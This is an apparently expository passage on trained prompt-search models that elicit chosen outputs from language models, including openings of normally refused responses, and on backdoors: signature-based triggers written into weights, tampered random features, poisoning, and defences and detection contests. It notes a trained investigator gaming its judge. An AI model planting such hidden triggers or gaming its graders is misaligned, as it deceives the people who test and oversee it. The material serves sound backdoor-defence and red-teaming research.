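The investigators of Li and colleagues take a specified target and learn from the tested model's responses to their prompts. If q(x | y) is the probability that an investigator proposes prompt x for target y, training tries to maximize the average of

ln p(y | x) + β₂ · ln p(x) − β₁ · ln q(x | y)

The first term rewards success, the second rewards fluent prompts, and the third rewards variety, because it is larger when the investigator spreads its proposals over many prompts. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the best possible investigator proposes prompts in proportion to p(x | y), as an ideal reverse model for the model under test would.

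In their main experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. The best q is then proportional to

p(y | x)^1.67 · p(x)^0.17

A prompt that makes the target ten times as probable gains a factor of about 46, while a prompt that is a million times less natural loses only a factor of 10. These settings therefore weight success much more heavily than fluency.

Training has three stages:

1. *Supervised training on reversed pairs.* The researchers took a million passages of web text, let Llama-3.1 8B continue each one by greedy decoding, and trained a copy of the model to predict the passage from the continuation. Running a model forward is easy, and every run supplies one solved example of the backward problem.
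2. *Preference optimization.* For each of 25,000 new targets, the investigator proposes five prompts, and the tested model computes the target's probability after each one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then takes pairs of these prompts and makes the investigator more likely to propose the better one.
3. *Diversity.* The researchers repeat stage 2 several times, each time lowering the score of prompts that earlier investigators would propose. They then combine all the investigators.

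In stage 2, DPO maximizes ln σ(β · (Δ₁ − Δ₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Δ₁ is how much the investigator's log-probability of proposing the better prompt has changed since its previous version, and Δ₂ is the same change for the worse prompt. Once Δ₁ − Δ₂ is large, increasing it further barely raises the objective, which limits how far the investigator drifts. This stage requires the tested model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

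DPO alone tends to settle on one strategy, usually a request to repeat the target. Stage 3 counters this with the score

ln p(y | x) − λ · ln q_earlier(x | y)

where λ = β₁ − β₂ = 0.5. Suppose the earlier investigators would propose one prompt with probability e^(−10) and another with probability e^(−60). The second gets a bonus of 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it wins unless the first makes the target at least e²⁵ times as probable. The procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which optimizes a complicated function by solving a series of simpler problems and averaging the solutions.

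Li and colleagues tested the result on 4,096 web texts that Llama-3.1 8B had produced from known prompts. The scores are log-probabilities of the target, so values closer to zero are better. Entropy measures the variety of the proposals.

| Investigator | Average score | Best proposal per target | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
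| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The first investigator mostly repeated the target. The second put a list of facts before it, and the third wrote text that leads into it naturally. For a passage about the red panda, the third made up the opening of a news report on the animal's genetics. On average, the combined system's proposals were worse than the first investigator's, but its best proposal was better. Proposals that share a strategy tend to fail on the same targets, so variety helps a searcher who can test many prompts with little compute and keep the best.

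### Exact strings and rubrics

Li and colleagues also used 574 exact strings that chat models normally avoid as targets. The investigator succeeded for only 2.6% of them after supervised training alone, and for 98.8% after DPO. They also cite GCG's 57% but warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because GCG's comes from Llama 2 and a different selection of strings. A more important difference is that GCG optimized 20 tokens, while the investigator could write 128 and learned to include the target with an instruction to repeat it. Its 98.8% therefore mainly measures whether Llama-3.1 8B will repeat a sentence on command, and a person could have written a template for that by hand.

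Rubric targets make this shortcut harder because they don't give the response's wording. Li and colleagues train one investigator to find a suitable response and another to find a prompt for it. A single investigator trained directly on the judge's scores averaged −1.13, the same as one trained with supervised learning. The two-stage version averaged −0.70, slightly better than the original prompts, which averaged −0.77.

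In one test, the researchers turned common misconceptions into 3,600 rubrics. For the belief that red makes bulls angry, the investigator generated a question about which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and the model's answer described the color and movement of the cape. With 25 attempts per rubric, the full system succeeded for 85.2% of rubrics. With supervised training alone, the investigator succeeded for 81.7%, so working prompts were probably common among ordinary questions on the right subject. For rubrics based on descriptions of personality disorders, the full system succeeded for 80.7% and the investigator with only supervised training for 75.5%.

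### The break-even point for an investigator

The training figures for the web-text experiment allow a rough estimate of when such an investigator saves more computation than its training used. The estimate assumes that all texts are about the same length, that generating a text takes as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it, and that training on a text takes three times as much. All models have eight billion parameters.

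| Step | Calculation | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and train on the reversed pairs | 1,000,000 × (1 + 3) | 4 million |
| Propose and test five prompts per target, in four rounds | 25,000 × 10 × 4 | 1 million |
| Train on five pairs of prompts per target, in four rounds | 25,000 × 40 × 4 | 4 million |
| Score proposals with the investigators from earlier rounds | 25,000 × 5 × (1 + 2 + 3) | 0.75 million |

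The 40 in the third row comes from ten prompts, each of which needs three passes for training and one for comparison with the previous investigator. The total is 9.75 million passes. A new target then requires 25 proposals and 25 tests, or 50 passes, compared with about 257,500 for a standard GCG search. The break-even point is

9,750,000 / (257,500 − 50) ≈ 38 targets

The number of targets needed to make up for the computation spent training the investigator depends heavily on the search method it replaces. Rando and Vaiter's random search needed about 29,000 evaluations per success on Mistral 7B. Compared with that, the investigator would save computation overall after about 340 targets. If working prompts are common enough that guessing finds one in 100 passes, it would take 195,000 targets. Amortized search is therefore most useful for targets that take a lot of computation to search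 for individually, provided that the trained model can find prompts for them.

The estimate leaves out failed training runs and the search for good settings, so the real cost is higher. A smaller investigator could lower it. Li and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter investigator matched the larger one when the target was an exact string. When the target was the opening of a response to a request that models normally refuse, the smaller one succeeded in 84% of cases and the larger one in 100%.

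### Where trained searchers fail

A trained searcher works best on targets like those it was trained on. The inverter built by Morris and colleagues exactly recovered 26.6% of prompts from the same collection as its training data, but only 10.5% of a set of coding prompts and 6.3% of a set of conversations with an assistant. The investigator's score of 2.6% on strings that chat models avoid has a similar cause, since its training pairs came from ordinary conversations. DPO on similar strings fixed this, but after too many rounds the investigator's performance fell sharply and it began to write gibberish.

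Both methods can also work less well when the tested model changes. The inverter's reconstructions had a token F1 score of 78 on Llama-2 7B, but 55 on the 13B version and 53 on the 70B version. Token F1 combines the share of proposed tokens that were right with the share of original tokens recovered. The investigator's prompts are text, so they don't depend on the exact values of a model's probabilities, but they also transferred unevenly. Prompts meant to elicit exact strings worked in 75.8% of cases on the larger Llama-3.3 70B, but in only about 10% on two commercial models from 2024.

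An investigator trained against a judge can also learn to get high scores from the judge without eliciting the intended behavior. When the target was only the opening of a response, a prompt could earn full reward by making the model write that opening and stop. Li and colleagues therefore required the response to continue and added a second model to judge its content. Some later prompts still called for a reply of a single sentence or line, which can technically pass such a test with very little content.

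A rubric can also fail to capture what the researchers meant. For the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the tested model went along with the story. This response met the rubric because it supported the false statement, but few readers would mistake fiction for a factual error. Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct was both the judge and the tested model in these experiments, so the judge may also fail to notice errors that the tested model makes.

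Very rare behaviors give an investigator almost nothing to learn from. If a prompt elicits a behavior once in a million responses, a thousand samples will almost always contain no example, and all prompts look equally bad. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a remedy that uses a separate proposal model to write examples of the behavior. The researchers can then compute how probable each example is under the tested model without waiting for it to occur. In its simplest form, a bound of this kind is

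ln P(behavior | x) ≥ average of [ln p(y | x) − ln s(y)]

where s is the proposal model, the average is over responses y that it writes, and every such response shows the behavior. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If s always writes the same response, s(y) is 1 and the bound is just the negative of the target loss for that string.

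Suppose changing the prompt makes every response that shows the behavior a thousand times as probable, raising the behavior's frequency from one in a billion to one in a million. Ordinary sampling would miss the difference, but the bound would rise by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the nonprofit lab Transluce developed such a bound, which also accounts for how strongly a response shows the behavior. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents that write realistic prompts for open models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5.

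The bound helps only if some unsuccessful prompts come closer to eliciting the behavior than others. A trigger hidden with cryptography can remove this difference, because the model responds to a wrong guess as if it had no trigger.

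## Triggers hidden with cryptography

A *backdoor* is a behavior that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input meets a secret condition. An input that meets the condition is a *trigger*, and the model's test for triggers is the *trigger rule*. Whoever plants a backdoor can choose the trigger rule so that triggers certainly exist but nobody else can feasibly find one.

A simple rule of this kind compares the input's hash with the stored hash of a secret password. Reading the rule doesn't reveal the password, but anyone who sees the password in use can copy it. Digital signatures avoid this weakness because each input needs its own signature.

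### Digital signatures

A signature scheme consists of three algorithms:

1. *Key generation* produces a secret signing key and a public verification key.
2. *Signing* takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature, which is a string of bits.
3. *Verification* takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and accepts or rejects the signature.

Leslie Lamport's scheme from the 1970s builds digital signatures from a one-way function. To prepare for signing a single bit, the signer picks two long random numbers, s₀ and s₁, and publishes their hashes. The signature on 0 is s₀, and the signature on 1 is s₁. Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare it with the published hash, but forging a signature on the other bit would require inverting the hash function. A longer message needs one pair for each bit.

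Each Lamport key can safely sign only one message. Once the signer has signed both 00 and 11, all four secret numbers are public, and anyone can sign 01. With later schemes, even someone who obtains signatures on many messages of their choice has only a negligible chance of efficiently producing a valid signature on a new one. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist.

### From a checksum to a signature

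Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. If the company plants a backdoor, it can later charge applicants to tell them which minor details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves their loans.

Their first version uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each. A group passes if the parity of its nonnegative numbers (whether their count is odd or even) matches its secret bit. When all groups pass, the altered model ignores its normal answer and returns the one set by the sign of another chosen number. An input chosen without knowledge of the secret bits passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 128, someone making a billion guesses per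 second for the age of the universe would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. But anyone who knows the bits can make an input pass by flipping at most one sign per group.

This protects the backdoor only from people who can't see the weights, because the secret bits are stored there. Someone who collects enough triggers can also work out the rule.

The second version replaces the checksum with a signature. It treats every input as three parts: the main content w, one bit y and a block of n bits σ. If h is the original model, the altered model computes

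h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)ʸ if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

The verification key is part of the altered model, and the company keeps the signing key. To turn an input into a trigger, the company leaves w unchanged, sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. This changes at most n + 1 bits. If those bits carry little meaning, the trigger looks much like the original input.

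Every possible w therefore has a trigger for each answer. But someone without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this holds even for someone with the altered model's complete description. The bank's accuracy tests would give the same results for both models.

The same rule could protect a behavior in a language model. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which fit into 35 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Every request would then have a 35-token suffix that activates the behavior. GCG would have almost no chance of finding this suffix, because the target loss does not reflect how many bits are wrong. The search might still find an ordinary prompt that elicits the same output from the original model, since the signature protects only the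 planted mechanism.

### Why old triggers don't help

Even if someone can get triggers for any inputs they choose, the signature scheme makes it infeasible to use these examples to make a new trigger, because that would require forging the key holder's signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the example triggers don't help anyone fool the model in other ways. An outsider can generate a new pair of keys, replace the verification key in a copy of the model and produce as many triggers for the copy as they want. Any method that uses real triggers to find the original model's other weaknesses would work just as well with triggers for the copy.

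A trigger works again if someone resends the whole input unchanged. But the signature covers the rest of the input, so one applicant's trigger doesn't work for another. Likewise, a leaked suffix for a language model would work only with the exact request the key holder made it for. Blocking that suffix wouldn't stop the key holder from making others.

### Further training

Training the model further typically wouldn't remove the bank's backdoor. On ordinary inputs, the signature check always outputs "invalid". Small changes to the weights inside the check don't alter this output, so the gradients for those weights are typically zero and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

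Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to whole networks. They combine three copies of a network with a unit that outputs the majority answer. A change to any one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent can't change the network.

That protection would give a bank good reason to be suspicious if it tried to train the model and saw no weights change. Making only the signature check immune would attract less attention. The proof also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's output. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, violates this assumption.

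### Building the check into a network

Ordinary network units can carry out the calculations in a signature check. If a and b are bits, then

a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)

a XOR b = a + b − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

where XOR is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. Together with NOT, which is 1 − a, these operations are enough for any fixed digital circuit.

Verifying a signature usually takes many steps in sequence, but a network has a fixed number of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by lengthening the signature to include a record of the whole verification. The network can then check all the steps in parallel and combine the results with one large AND. Four layers are enough for one family of lattice-based signatures.

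A soft prompt might get around a carelessly built check. The XOR formula gives 1 when both inputs are 0.5, so numbers that aren't bits can produce results that no token prompt could. The network can prevent this by first converting each number to 0 or 1 according to its sign. ReLU units can only approximate that conversion because their output is continuous, so a narrow range of inputs still gives values between 0 and 1, which the designer has to make harmless.

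Draguns and colleagues (2024) brought this approach to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They wrote the trigger rule directly into the weights instead of having the model learn it from examples, as Kaneko (2026) explains in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Draguns and colleagues say that defenders can't elicit the backdoor even with full access to the weights, and they report that it withstood existing methods of removing backdoors. They don't claim that it is completely undetectable to someone who inspects the weights.

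Inspection may well reveal such a circuit, because trained weights rarely implement exact logic. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) even puts the check in a separate block beside an image classifier. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the image, and a decoder extracts them. If the signature is valid for the message, the block's output replaces the classifier's.

Someone who locates the check can bypass it by setting its result to "valid" inside the network, a step similar to activation steering. They can then observe what the model does without having a trigger. With a password rule, the designer can prevent this by encrypting the planted behavior under a key derived from the password. Forcing the check to pass would then produce only gibberish.

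### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction leaves no visible circuit. It applies to a simple type of network with random Fourier features, which classifies an input x by the sign of

w₁ · cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ · x + bₘ))

The training program draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and the numbers bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then trains only the weights wᵢ.

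A dishonest trainer follows this program exactly but tampers with the random vectors. They pick a secret vector k and draw each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. To activate the backdoor, they add k to the input. This shifts the argument of every cosine by almost exactly an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. If g · k is 3.5, adding k changes the cosine to about −0.81. Because every term changes sign, the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. The proof assumes that the original sum isn't too close to zero.

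The tampered vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. Anyone who knows k can recognize the layers by computing gᵢ · k. Without k, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these vectors from untampered ones, provided that at least one of two lattice problems is hard in the worst case for efficient quantum algorithms. The problems are estimating the length of a lattice's shortest vector and finding a full set of short independent vectors, each with a polynomial margin of error allowed. Under this assumption, even someone with all the weights and training data cannot detect the backdoor.

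The theorem allows k to change as few as d^ε of an input's d numbers, for any fixed ε above zero. But the guarantee then depends on a lattice problem in only d^ε dimensions being hard. If d = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, k changes ten numbers, and lattice problems in ten dimensions are easy. In practice, k would have to change hundreds of numbers for the theorem to offer much assurance.

The backdoor is also easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get k, then use it on any input. It is an open question whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both hidden from someone inspecting the weights and resistant to copying. It is also unknown whether the tampered vectors would survive further training of the first layer. Ordinary language models train all their layers, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

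Even with a proof that the company ran the right program on the right data, the bank would still have to supply the random numbers itself, or generate them with the company in a way that neither side can control.

The construction also limits verification. Suppose an honest training method for such networks always produced classifiers that withstand small changes to the input. A tampered version would have an adversarial input near almost every input. An efficient verifier that certified the honest classifiers and never issued a false certificate would distinguish them from tampered ones, which the theorem rules out. Certification would therefore need more than the finished model, such as evidence of how the trainer chose the random numbers.

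### Signatures as a defense

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, from three years earlier, uses signatures for the opposite purpose. It starts with a classifier that small changes to the input can fool, and makes those changes infeasible to compute.

Each legitimate input x comes with a signature and a verification key. The classifier checks the signature and refuses to answer if it is invalid. An attacker who changes x to x′ therefore needs a valid signature on x′. Such a signature exists, and an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying every string of the right length, but no efficient attacker can find it.

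The attacker could instead replace the verification key with one whose signing key they know. To prevent this, the input stores the key in an error-correcting code, which still decodes to the original key as long as the attacker stays within the permitted number of changes. The classifier's error rate under efficient attacks is then only negligibly higher than its error rate without an attack. Attackers with unlimited time do at least as well as they did against the original classifier, if they may also change the bits of the signature.

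Some classifiers can't refuse to answer, for example when they read traffic signs for a car. A separate construction covers such classifiers for a specially designed task. The classifier's error rate is close to zero under efficient attacks and about one half under attacks with unlimited computation.

The defense depends on limiting how much of the input an attacker can change. Each input carries its own key, so a valid signature proves only that nobody altered the input after signing. Someone who writes the whole input can generate a key and sign anything, and chatbot users usually write the whole prompt.

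The paper also proves a converse. Suppose that attackers with unlimited time do better against some classifier than efficient attackers do, and that legitimate inputs are easy to generate. Then one can efficiently generate logic formulas that almost always have a satisfying assignment, but for which no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding one. Proving this supposition true for any classifier would therefore show that P ≠ NP, settling a central open problem in mathematics, which is why all these constructions rely on unproved assumptions.

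### Four tasks for a defender

Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a model has a backdoor, eliciting the planted behavior, and removing it. The two constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues show how much these tasks can differ.

| Task | Signature check written openly into the weights | Tampered random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the backdoor | Infeasible with queries alone; may be possible by inspecting the weights | Infeasible even with the weights and training data |
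| Elicit the planted behavior with an input | Infeasible without the signing key | Infeasible to find the secret vector, but easy after seeing one input before and after activation |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | Possible by finding the check and reading the verification key | Infeasible at first, but easy after seeing one such pair |
| Remove the backdoor | Possible by cutting out the check, once someone finds it | Possible by training again with trustworthy random numbers |

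If the signature check is written openly, a defender can know the exact trigger rule and still be unable to write a trigger. But they can run the check on incoming prompts and recognize a trigger when it arrives, even if every search for one fails.

Both constructions let the attacker set the weights or the random numbers directly, but Kaneko argues that labels on poisoned training data can't install a rule this hard to learn.

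### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this kind of recognition as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from a known class, with outputs 0 and 1, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A referee draws a random input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* from the same class that gives the wrong answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
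4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random because otherwise the game could be hopeless for the defender. An attacker who could choose everything could take two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. They draw a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, label them with the function they received, and use the labeled sample to predict the answer on the suspicious input. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input where f and f* differ. The defender repeats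 this many times and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε of one in a million, Christiano and colleagues' bound gives an error rate of about 1.5%.

Their general prediction method takes exponential time, but the same strategy becomes efficient for sufficiently small ε if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples.

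Recognition can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If f and f* disagree on the trigger, they disagree on every input that leads to the same two leaves. Such inputs must be extremely rare, so at least one of the two leaves must be 30 or more checks deep. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise an alarm if the leaf is unusually deep.

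If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no comparable method works for all polynomial-size circuits. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites circuits so that, if two circuits have the same size and behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose output bits look random to anyone without its key. They then modify the key so that it still computes every output except the one for the trigger x*, store the wrong bit for x*, and obfuscate the resulting circuit.

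A defender who has both the trigger and the whole circuit still can't tell whether the stored bit is right. Without the full key, 0 and 1 look equally likely, and the obfuscation hides that the circuit treats x* differently. This hiding is stronger than that of the open signature check, which lets a defender recognize a trigger once they have it.

The example is artificial because the original function's answers look random, whereas a person might notice a wrong answer from a useful classifier. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, though they think trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender who knew the original key could easily spot the trigger, so a record of how someone built the model might provide information that is hidden in its weights.

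A filter that sees only the prompt is at a further disadvantage. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters much weaker than the model can't recognize some harmful prompts.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that turns an input into a trigger, the averages for the original input and the trigger are nearly the same. The method needs only a fixed number of runs and assumes nothing about the suspicious model, but the correct answers must vary smoothly with the input, because otherwise averaging would also spoil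 good answers.

An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make larger changes to the input or protect the signature with an error-correcting code. For text, the defender could have another program reword every prompt, since changing one signed character invalidates an ordinary signature. This defense would also fail if the attacker signed only features that survive rewording.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, relies on the structure of the correct answers instead. A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer is the parity of some unknown subset of those bits. For any input x and any string r of the same length, the correct answers satisfy

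f(x) = f(x XOR r) XOR f(r)

where XOR combines the strings bit by bit. The defender never runs the suspicious model on x itself. They pick a random r, run the model on r and on x XOR r, and combine the two answers. Each of these inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the attacker can't steer them toward a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent attempts reduces this to about 0.12%, even if x is a trigger.

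According to Christiano and colleagues' summary, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives efficient methods for correcting individual answers when the correct function is almost linear or almost polynomial. For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The correct output of a language model has no known structure of this kind, so these guarantees don't apply to it.

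## Triggers learned from poisoned training data

Most backdoors studied in language models come from data poisoning. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response, and the model learns the pairing through ordinary training. This takes less access than writing a signature check into the weights, because the attacker can poison the data without access to the model itself. But the attacker can only use trigger rules that the model can learn through training.

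### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko represents the trigger rule as a function V that is 1 for triggers and 0 for all other inputs. Training counts as poisoning-based if V affects it only through labels. The training procedure receives inputs drawn from a distribution D, each with its label V(x), and pairs the inputs labeled 1 with the planted response. The network's design, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D to suit V, for instance by putting a trigger phrase into half the inputs, and may even run the training. But the backdoor must work on new inputs from the same D.

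Two error rates measure whether the poisoning works. The first, ε₁, is the share of triggers that fail to produce the planted response, and the second, ε₀, is the share of other inputs that produce it. Both must be low, because a model that always gave the planted response would have ε₁ = 0 without distinguishing triggers from other inputs.

Let Train(S) be the model that results from training on the labeled sample S, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the planted response to x. Kaneko's Lemma 1 observes that

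h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

predicts V, and that its error rate on new inputs is at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

For example, if half the inputs are triggers, with ε₁ = 6% and ε₀ = 4%, the prediction is wrong 5% of the time. A procedure that turns labeled examples into accurate predictions is a learning algorithm, so anyone who installs a rule by poisoning has also learned it. A defender with the same number of labeled examples can run the same procedure and expect similar accuracy.

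It follows that any rule an efficient poisoning procedure can install is efficiently learnable, so a defender with enough labeled examples can reconstruct it. Keeping a key secret doesn't change this. A defender with full access can read a key that is part of the model's input, and a key in the weights got there through the labels, so the lemma applies to it.

The theorem does not cover the signature check or the tampered random vectors, because they are put into the model in other ways. It also does not cover an attacker who computes special training inputs from the secret or has the model call an outside program. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a model of unknown origin, since whoever trained it could have edited the weights afterward.

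### Two secret rules in four models

Kaneko tested the prediction on sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker holds 16 secret weights, multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sequence is a trigger if the sum leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In a smaller version with two numbers, weights of 3 and 7, a divisor of 10 and a threshold of 5, the input (4, 5) gives 3 × 4 + 7 × 5 = 47. The remainder is 7, so this input is a trigger.

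In the easy version of the rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so only the number in one secret position matters, and a learner can try all 16 positions. In the hard version, all the weights are random, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ keys. Recovering the weights from labeled examples is a problem called Learning With Rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard for long enough sequences.

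The attacker fine-tuned each model to write a fixed sentence in response to triggers. The defender fine-tuned a copy of the same base model, with the same number of labeled examples, to answer whether an input is a trigger. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, their accuracy on new inputs was as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
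|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

For the easy rule, both sides started near 50% with ten triggers and improved together. For the hard rule, both sides stayed between 48% and 52% regardless of the amount of data. Llama-3-8B gave the planted response to 30% of new triggers under the hard rule, but also to 30% of the other inputs.

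The attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly under the hard rule, so they had memorized many examples without learning the rule. Memorization might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers.

Kaneko acknowledges that sixteen numbers are too few for the cryptographic assumption to guarantee anything. The argument for hardness is that gradient-based training is known to fail on rules of this kind, but another algorithm might still recover the key from the same examples.

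The attacker and defender also had similar accuracy on three published types of backdoor. For triggers based on sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. The corresponding figures were 79% and 80% for writing style, and 90% and 88% for word statistics.

### Where the labeled examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender has labeled triggers from the attacker's own distribution, which a model's weights don't supply. If a backdoor has one fixed password, a single labeled trigger already contains it. Kaneko states that the result compares how hard reconstruction and installation are once the defender has the examples. In practice, the examples might come from testers or from investigating an attack.

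One experiment tried to obtain the defender's examples from the model. A trigger had to contain all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. With correct labels, attacker and defender needed nearly the same number of examples to get their error down to 5%. Kaneko then replaced the defender's examples with inputs proposed by Piccolo, an existing search method, mixed with ordinary text and labeled by whether the backdoored model gave the planted response. For one or two strings, these examples worked as well as the correctly labeled ones. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000. Piccolo's search also aimed at the exact planted response, which a real defender might not know.

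Reconstructing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a defender can find a trigger. With some signature schemes, such as ECDSA, anyone can compute the verification key from a few signed messages. A training procedure written to do this could therefore learn the signature check from labeled examples and build it into a model. A defender could repeat the procedure and recognize every trigger, but be unable to sign a new one. Gradient descent is very unlikely to discover such a check by itself, but Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule this out.

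The reverse also happens, and far more often: a search finds an input that works and reveals almost nothing about the rule.

### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The competition's organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to plant 1,000 triggers in each. Every trigger was a text that made the model produce one of 100 target strings, and each target had ten triggers. Participants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the weights of both the altered and the original models. They had to reconstruct the other 800 triggers. According to the competition's CodaLab page, they could submit 20 guesses per target, each 5 to 50 tokens long.

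Two scores measured success. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) compared the model's output after each guess with the target. Recall compared the guesses with the planted triggers:

recall = average over planted triggers y of [max over guesses x of BLEU(x, y)]

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning team for the smaller model reached a REASR of 98.7% but a recall of only 16.7%. Random sentences resembling the known triggers would have had a recall of 14% to 17%, because some words match by chance. In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024), the winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, state that no participant correctly identified the planted triggers. A later analysis, *Evaluating and Improving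 the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026), puts the random baseline at 14%, less than three percentage points below the best result.

Working triggers, by contrast, took little compute to find, even though the organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches. GCG with its usual settings had a REASR of only 6.8%. Straznickas and colleagues changed its loss to give more weight to the target's least likely token, since one wrong token is enough to derail greedy decoding. They also tuned its settings, which cut the average time per successful search from 120 to 17 seconds on one A100. At that speed, finding 20 prompts for each of the 80 remaining targets takes less than eight hours.

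### Why accidental triggers hide planted ones

Straznickas and colleagues also started GCG at triggers they knew to be planted. The search found no improvement on about 33% of them in the final model and only 5.5% in the practice model, and stayed where it was. From the others, it moved to prompts that made the target even more likely. Minimizing the target loss can therefore lead a search away from the planted trigger.

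Training raises the target's probability after a planted trigger until the model produces the target reliably, but creates little pressure to raise it further. It therefore doesn't ensure that the planted trigger elicits the target better than every other possible prompt.

Low error rates don't prevent accidental triggers either, because ε₀ is an average over inputs from D. If D consists of ordinary text, errors on gibberish hardly affect the average. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of twenty tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10³⁰ of them produced a given target by accident. There would be 10⁶⁴ accidental triggers and only ten planted ones. A search that found working prompts without favoring the planted ones would return a planted trigger about once in 10⁶³ successes.

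So finding some working prompt is almost no evidence of how likely a search is to find a particular one. It also isn't good evidence that someone planted a backdoor, since GCG finds prompts for chosen strings in models that nobody has tampered with. Better evidence of a backdoor would be that the same search is much harder on a clean copy of the model.

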